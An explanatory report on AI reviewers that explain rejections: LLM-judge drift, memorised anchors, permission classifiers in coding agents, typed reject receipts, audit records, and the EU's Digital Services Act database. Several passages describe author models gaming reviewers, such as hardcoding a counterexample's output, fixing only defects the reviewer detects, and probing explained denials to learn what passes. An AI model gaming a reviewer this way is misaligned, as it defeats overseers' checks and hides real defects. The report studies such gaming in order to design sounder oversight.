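Reading the samples revealed problems that did not show up in the scores. For example, some comparisons between stand-up specials relied on shared tags even though the shows came from very different cultural contexts. When such a pattern recurs, Netflix's experts revise the guidelines for the raters and the judges, which changes the intended standard.

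Kong and colleagues also treat a sustained fall in the share of explanations that pass the first time as a sign that the author model has got worse. A stricter judge would also lower that share, so the human labels are needed to tell the two causes apart.

### What a changing mix of grounds can reveal

Recorded reasons may show which of a reviewer's standards have changed. In Guo's study, Opus 4.6 questioned a paper's novelty in 18% of its reviews, while later Claude models did so in 46–83%. A developer who saw that increase alongside a rise in rejections would know to examine the instruction on novelty first.

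The mix of grounds for rejection can also change because the work has changed. If complaints about missing error handling triple, the author model may have started leaving it out. The developer can check whether the reviewer now makes the same complaint about anchors it used to accept, which would show that the reviewer has changed.

The new complaints may also be old ones in different words. The new version of the reviewer might write "missing error handling" where the old one wrote "fragile code", with no change in what gets rejected. Sorting both versions' reasons into the same categories helps, but if an AI model does the sorting, the same version of that model has to sort both sets.

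To separate content from wording, Guo removed the scores from both Opus versions' critiques of 79 papers and asked a GPT model to rate each paper from the critique alone. The acceptance rate was 35 points lower with the newer version's critiques than with the older version's. The gap shrank to 24 points after another model rewrote all the critiques in neutral language. Most of the effect seems to come from content, though the rewriting may have removed some content too.

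The newer version's rewritten critiques typically listed 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 in the older version's. A GPT model checked the critiques against 30 of the papers and found support for 83% of the weaknesses the newer version listed and 87% of those the older one listed. A rule requiring checkable grounds would therefore have done little to prevent this drift, because most of the additional weaknesses were real.

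Sometimes the reasons stay the same while the score changes. Zhang and Yang had a language model compare old and new rationales for proposals whose scores had moved by at least a point. The two rationales made essentially the same assessment in 46% of cases for a Qwen model, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. The newer Qwen model listed more defects per proposal while giving higher scores, so an auditor who counted complaints would have concluded that it had become stricter. The Mistral model that gave almost every proposal the same score still wrote specific comments about each one.

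### When anchors mislead

Anchors become outdated as people's idea of good work changes, so Li recommends relabelling them periodically. When replacing anchors, a developer can have the same version of the reviewer score both the old and new sets, so that a difference in scores caused by the new items isn't mistaken for drift.

The anchors may also leak into training data. A reviewer that has memorised the human labels will agree with them even if its standards have changed for everything else. Public items are especially risky. Given only the titles of 60 papers with published decisions, Opus 5.5 recognised 28, and it named the correct first author all 27 times it gave a name. Sunkavalli tested for memorisation by asking models to continue public essays from their first 150 words and found no sign of it, but notes that such tests are weak. Keeping the anchors private is safer, though a developer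 who uses a hosted reviewer still has to send them to the provider.

Even fresh, private anchors may not resemble the work that the reviewer normally sees. When Zhang and Yang compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, the two versions' scores fell on opposite sides of the acceptance threshold for 12.5% of anchors but 33% of a larger set of proposals. Drift also varies with the type of work. After the Mistral update that ruined its scoring of proposals, the model could still tell sound code from buggy code, although it became more lenient. A developer who uses one reviewer for several kinds of work therefore needs anchors for each.

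Anchors can't show how a reviewer will handle work unlike the anchor set. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) reports that most judges trained on current models' responses have trouble judging those of future models. A new author model might write correct programs in an unfamiliar style, and an unchanged reviewer might reject many of them. The reviewer's anchor scores would stay the same, so the developer would wrongly conclude that the work had got worse. Fresh human labels, like those Netflix collects each week, could reveal the mistake.

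## What compulsory reasons have done in practice

Some reviewers already have to give a reason with every rejection. In two widely used coding agents, the permission reviewer explains each denial to the agent, which can act on the explanation immediately. In the European Union, online platforms must explain each decision to remove or restrict a user's content and file a copy in a public database. The platforms use both software and people as reviewers, and most of the rejected authors are human, but the duty covers billions of decisions and researchers have studied the results.

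### Denials in coding agents

OpenAI's Auto-review and Anthropic's auto mode both send the agent the reason for a denial and tell it not to pursue the blocked outcome by another route. In an example Anthropic gives from its own staff's use, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and the classifier blocked Claude when it tried to use a role with full administrative control. An agent that knows the role was too broad can ask for a narrower one.

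Both systems also stop an agent after repeated denials. Anthropic's limit is three in a row or twenty in a session, after which the user has to approve actions manually or, if there is no user, the software ends the process. These limits also restrict how much an agent can learn about the reviewer, since each explained denial reveals a little about what the reviewer will accept. OpenAI monitors for agents that try to game the reviewer and cites such attempts as a reason for its limit.

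A reviewer can also fail to reach a verdict in time. OpenAI reports these timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. Without that distinction, the agent might abandon a good plan because a server was slow.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative count from OpenAI's internal use:

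| | Actions |
|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 |
| Stayed inside the sandbox, so needed no review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed | 720 |
| Approved | 713 |
| Denied | 7 |
| Agent continued by a safer route after a denial | 4 |
| Agent stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, the same work would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three. Seven denials are too few to estimate a recovery rate reliably, but Trębacz and colleagues also report that the agent finds an acceptable solution after more than half of all denials.

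An agent's recovery after a denial doesn't show that the denial was right. The agent may have replaced a dangerous action with a safe one, or a harmless action with a slower harmless one. Anthropic says the second case, a false rejection, sets the agent back by one retry, after which it usually finds an alternative.

Mistaken denials could easily outnumber correct ones. At the 0.4% false-rejection rate Anthropic measured, 10,000 harmless actions would produce 40 mistaken denials. If the same traffic contained ten dangerous actions and the classifier caught eight, 40 of the 48 denials would be wrong. The agent might recover from nearly all of these mistakes, and few users would notice more than a slightly slower task.

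Anthropic also reports that about 10% of one customer's sessions included a denial, and calls this evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. The figure can't establish either claim, because a classifier that blocked actions at random could produce the same number. Rechecking a sample of the denials would be a better test.

### Reject receipts

An agent may misread a written rationale. One alternative is a *typed reject receipt*, a record with fixed fields that a program can read. *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (Liu, Ma and Tafazolli, 2026) describes one designed for mobile phone networks. An AI planner proposes changes, such as putting a transmitter to sleep when few people are using it, and a separate program called the executor decides whether to apply them. The executor may refuse because the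 planner's information is out of date or because another task is using the same equipment.

The receipt can contain the following information:

| Information | What the planner can do with it |
|---|---|
| Conditions that the request violated | Revise the request so that it violates fewer |
| A required field that needs repair | Supply or correct it |
| The range of acceptable values for a setting | Choose a value in the range |
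| The version of the equipment's state that the request was tied to | Check the current state and plan again |
| When to retry, and which task has reserved the equipment | Wait |
| Whether the rejection is final | Stop |

For example, if the planner asks to cut a transmitter's power by half, the receipt might give an acceptable range of zero to 20%. The planner can then ask for 20%. An empty range means that no value is acceptable.

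The executor uses the same fields to decide whether to evaluate a resubmission. It does so only if something relevant has changed, such as a value moving into the acceptable range or a condition no longer being violated. After two resubmissions in a row without progress, the case goes to a person. With a limit of three retries, the executor evaluates a request at most four times.

Liu and colleagues tested the receipt in a simulation with three groups of 720 rejected requests. One planner resubmitted each request unchanged, another used the receipt to repair it, and a third used the receipt under the limits just described:

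| | Unchanged request | Receipt | Receipt with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairable requests safely completed | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Temporarily impossible requests safely completed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Permanently impossible requests still unresolved after 24 submissions | 100% | 50% | 0% |

The receipt was the deciding factor for repairable requests. Persistence was enough to overcome temporary obstacles, although the planner without a receipt needed up to 16 evaluations, while the others needed no more than two. The receipt alone was not enough for impossible requests, because the planner without limits kept trying to repair them even though no acceptable value existed.

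These results probably overstate how much the receipt helps. An AI agent that received a bare "no" would try something different, so a planner that repeats itself exactly is a weak comparison. The planners were also scripts written to use the receipt correctly, and Liu and colleagues leave tests with language models to future work.

A detailed reason is also less useful when only one thing is likely to be wrong. In a separate experiment by Liu and colleagues, every refusal had the same cause, out-of-date information. After each refusal, the controller checked the current state of the network, recalculated and immediately tried again, without reading a receipt. All 343 second attempts succeeded, and the controller delivered 89.9% of data transfers on time, compared with 77.3% when it waited for its next scheduled decision.

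Receipts can also work outside telecommunications. *StateRAG* (2026) describes a system that answers questions using retrieved documents and checks each update to its working record. A rejection lists the faulty field, the type of error, the value found and the value required. In one example, the model attributes a passage to one search when it came from another. The feedback names both searches, so the model can pick a passage that the right search returned.

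A receipt can be complete and still be false, so *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a formal account of when people may rely on AI systems, defines a safeguard as *reject-sound* if each rejection names a check that the request failed and gives a valid reason for the failure. Every rejection is then correct under the system's own specification. But the safeguard needs to name only one failed check, so an author model that fixes that fault may be rejected for another on its next attempt. Listing every failed check at once would avoid the extra rounds.

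The condition only makes sense where someone has written the standard down as a list of checks, which is rarely possible for essays.

### What the author model and the auditor need

An author model needs reasons that identify what to change, and an auditor needs enough information to judge whether the rejection was correct and whether the reviewer would have decided the same way about similar work. Giving both of them all the detail is risky because an author model may use it to pass the review without meeting the underlying standard.

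For example, a reviewer might reject a sorting function because it loses duplicate values, and report that [3, 3, 1] comes back as [1, 3]. The author model could correct how the function handles duplicates, or it could add a line that returns [1, 3, 3] for that one list. Both versions would pass if the reviewer only reran its counterexample, so it should test the revised function on other lists with duplicates, which the author model hasn't seen.

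The risk is greater in training, where an author model may receive thousands of reasons and a reward each time its work is accepted. If the reviewer often objects to missing error handling but never detects wrong units, the author model has an incentive to fix only the first. Reasons could help it learn to do this faster, but withholding them would not remove the incentive. In an experiment described earlier, models learned from rewards alone to get around a verifier's faulty rule against English.

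A sensible division is to give the author model facts about its work and keep facts about the reviewer for the auditor:

| Information | Author model | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| The defect, its location and the requirement it breaks | Yes | Yes |
| A failing input | One | All |
| Inputs reserved for testing the repair | No | Yes |
| The reviewer's score and threshold | Usually not | Yes |
| Versions of the reviewer and its instructions | No | Yes |
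| Everything the reviewer saw | No | Yes |

Thresholds are the hardest case. The author model should know a limit that is itself the requirement, such as a maximum power level for a transmitter. But when the limit is only a stand-in for quality, such as a minimum readability score for an essay, disclosing it encourages the author model to chop up its sentences until the score is high enough.

Parts of this arrangement already exist. Liu and colleagues' system keeps a separate audit record that lists the versions of the models, tools and policies involved and links to the evidence. It writes the record after the decision, so recording doesn't slow the network down. In tests, about three-quarters of approved actions had the full record, and the rest had a shorter one.

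*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a stricter version. The system records every accepted and rejected operation with a reason code, and links the records cryptographically so that later tampering is easier to detect. A second program, which shares no decision code with the first, then works out from the records what each verdict should have been. This can expose a rejection that broke the rules, but not a bad rule. The records leave out the model's private reasoning, which the second program doesn't need.

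The author model and the auditor should get different amounts of the same reason. If the reviewer writes a separate explanation for each, the author model might receive a pretext that never appears in the audit record. Copying the author model's version directly from the auditor's avoids this. The auditor's record should also note which parts the author model received, so that someone who suspects gaming can check whether the author model's work changed only in the ways that the disclosed reasons made advantageous.

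When reviewers withhold information, an author model may need more attempts or give up on work it could have repaired. It is not known how large these effects are or how much gaming the division prevents. Liu and colleagues' simulation does not help answer these questions because its scripted planners could not learn to exploit a receipt.

### The Digital Services Act

Reasons given under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, also have two readers. Article 17 requires a company that removes or restricts a user's content to send the user a "clear and specific" *statement of reasons*. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) summarises what the statement must contain: the restriction, the facts behind it, any use of automation, the law or contract term the content broke and why, and how to contest the decision. Article 24 requires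 online platforms to send a copy to the European Commission, the EU's executive body, for a public database.

In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.8 billion statements of reasons from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Platforms reported that 43% of the decisions were fully automated. The most common ground was "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", the category for breaches of a platform's rules that fit nowhere else.

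These totals mostly reflect a few large companies rather than platforms in general. According to *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, a website that summarises the database, Google Shopping alone can file hundreds of millions of statements about delisted products in a month.

Kaushal and colleagues analyzed an early sample of 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023. Platforms have to fill in a field that is supposed to set out the facts and circumstances of the decision. Google Shopping used the same paragraph in 99.5% of its statements, listing the kinds of information it takes into account. TikTok used one sentence in 98.5% of its statements: "The decision was taken pursuant to own-initiative investigations." That explains how the case began but not what was wrong with the video. Facebook and Instagram used two sentences between them, one stating only that the content violated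 the terms of use and the other only that the account did.

The online marketplace AliExpress showed that reasons can be specific when it told one seller that a product resembled another brand's logo closely enough to confuse customers. But most of its explanations were in Chinese, which made them hard for many people in Europe to check.

The reasons in the database may look worse than the ones users receive. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that platforms must remove personal data before filing a statement, and that the public version leaves out the options for contesting a decision. The public version also leaves out the moderated content. Unlike the user, a researcher who reads that a post broke the rules on harassment doesn't know what the post said, and so can't tell whether the platform was right.

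This is the reverse of the division proposed for AI reviewers, in which the auditor gets more than the author. At 21 million statements a day, checking one in a thousand for a minute each would take about 44 full-time checkers. A regulator or a large platform could afford that, but the checkers would need to see the content.

### What the database lets researchers check

Studies published in 2025 mostly found that the database doesn't allow the scrutiny its designers intended. *Big data, small answers* (Groesch, Birrer and colleagues, 2025) examined the database's design and 3.52 billion statements, and concluded that it lacks key data for scrutinising decisions and that the platforms' reporting may be unreliable. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (Shahi, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) studied 1.58 billion decisions from the months around the 2024 European elections and found that platforms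 still gave vague grounds and neglected optional fields, as they had in the early months.

Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, are more positive. They agree that the statements give little context and justify decisions without explaining how the platform reached them, but they point out that the database also exposed contradictions. X, formerly Twitter, reported that people had made all of its decisions, while its published reports mentioned automated tools. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) found that X also filed only 466,000 statements for a period in which it reported more than two million moderation actions.

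Researchers found both contradictions by comparing the database with the company's other publications. They needed only a count and a field recording who or what had decided, not informative explanations. The database has so far worked better as a log of decisions than as a collection of reasons, which is roughly what one would expect on the audit view.

Even the database of statements has gaps. New rules from July 2025 standardised the platforms' separate summary reports and aligned the database's categories with them. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) later checked 630 million statements from eight social media companies and found problems with all eight. LinkedIn filed its statements almost immediately, but TikTok took a median of 18 days and X took 31, so an auditor watching for a sudden change in X's standards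 would learn of it about a month late.

The required figures also leave out how often the platforms are wrong. Davy argues in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that counts of removals and appeals can't show whether moderation is accurate. Measuring accuracy would require the share of removals that were correct and the share of violating content that the platform caught. A platform could file a perfect statement of reasons for every removal without providing either figure.

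### Telling a useful reason from boilerplate

Boilerplate is text that would be equally true of almost any rejection. The length of a statement is a poor guide to whether it is boilerplate. Google Shopping's standard paragraph ran to more than 400 characters and was no help to a seller. But many of its statements also gave a ground in another field, and the most common was "Promotional overlay on image". A seller who reads those four words can find the advertising banner in the product photo and remove it.

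Adding more fields doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) finds that each of the 35 fields in the database's format is relevant to at least one of ten questions that a record of a decision should answer, but a platform can still fill a relevant field with a stock phrase. And when a list of categories includes "other", a reviewer can always choose it to avoid giving a reason that someone could refute. A high share of "other" may also mean that the list lacks a category it needs, so a developer should read a sample of those rejections before blaming the reviewer.

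Repetition revealed the platforms' boilerplate, but it will be a less useful sign with AI reviewers, because a language model can word every rejection differently, and mention the author's function names, while making the same empty complaint. A better test is to show a checker a rejected program and five reasons, one from its own rejection and four from rejections of similar programs. If the checker can't tell which reason belongs to the program, the reasons aren't specific. A reason that passes can still be false, so someone still has to run the counterexample or read the line of code it cites.

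A company that breaks the Digital Services Act can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, but Kaushal and colleagues found it unclear whether giving generic reasons counts as a breach. A stock sentence takes the platform almost no effort, while a specific one takes work and gives the user something to dispute. A platform with millions of decisions to explain will therefore tend to use stock sentences unless someone penalises it for doing so.

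An automated pipeline can respond much faster. If a reviewer claims that a program crashes on an empty list, the pipeline can test that before the rejection takes effect, and return the rejection to the reviewer if the program doesn't crash. The reviewer must then find a real defect, accept the work, or pass the case to a person. No regulator could check the reasons given for 21 million posts and product listings a day, but checking a claim about code may take less than a second.
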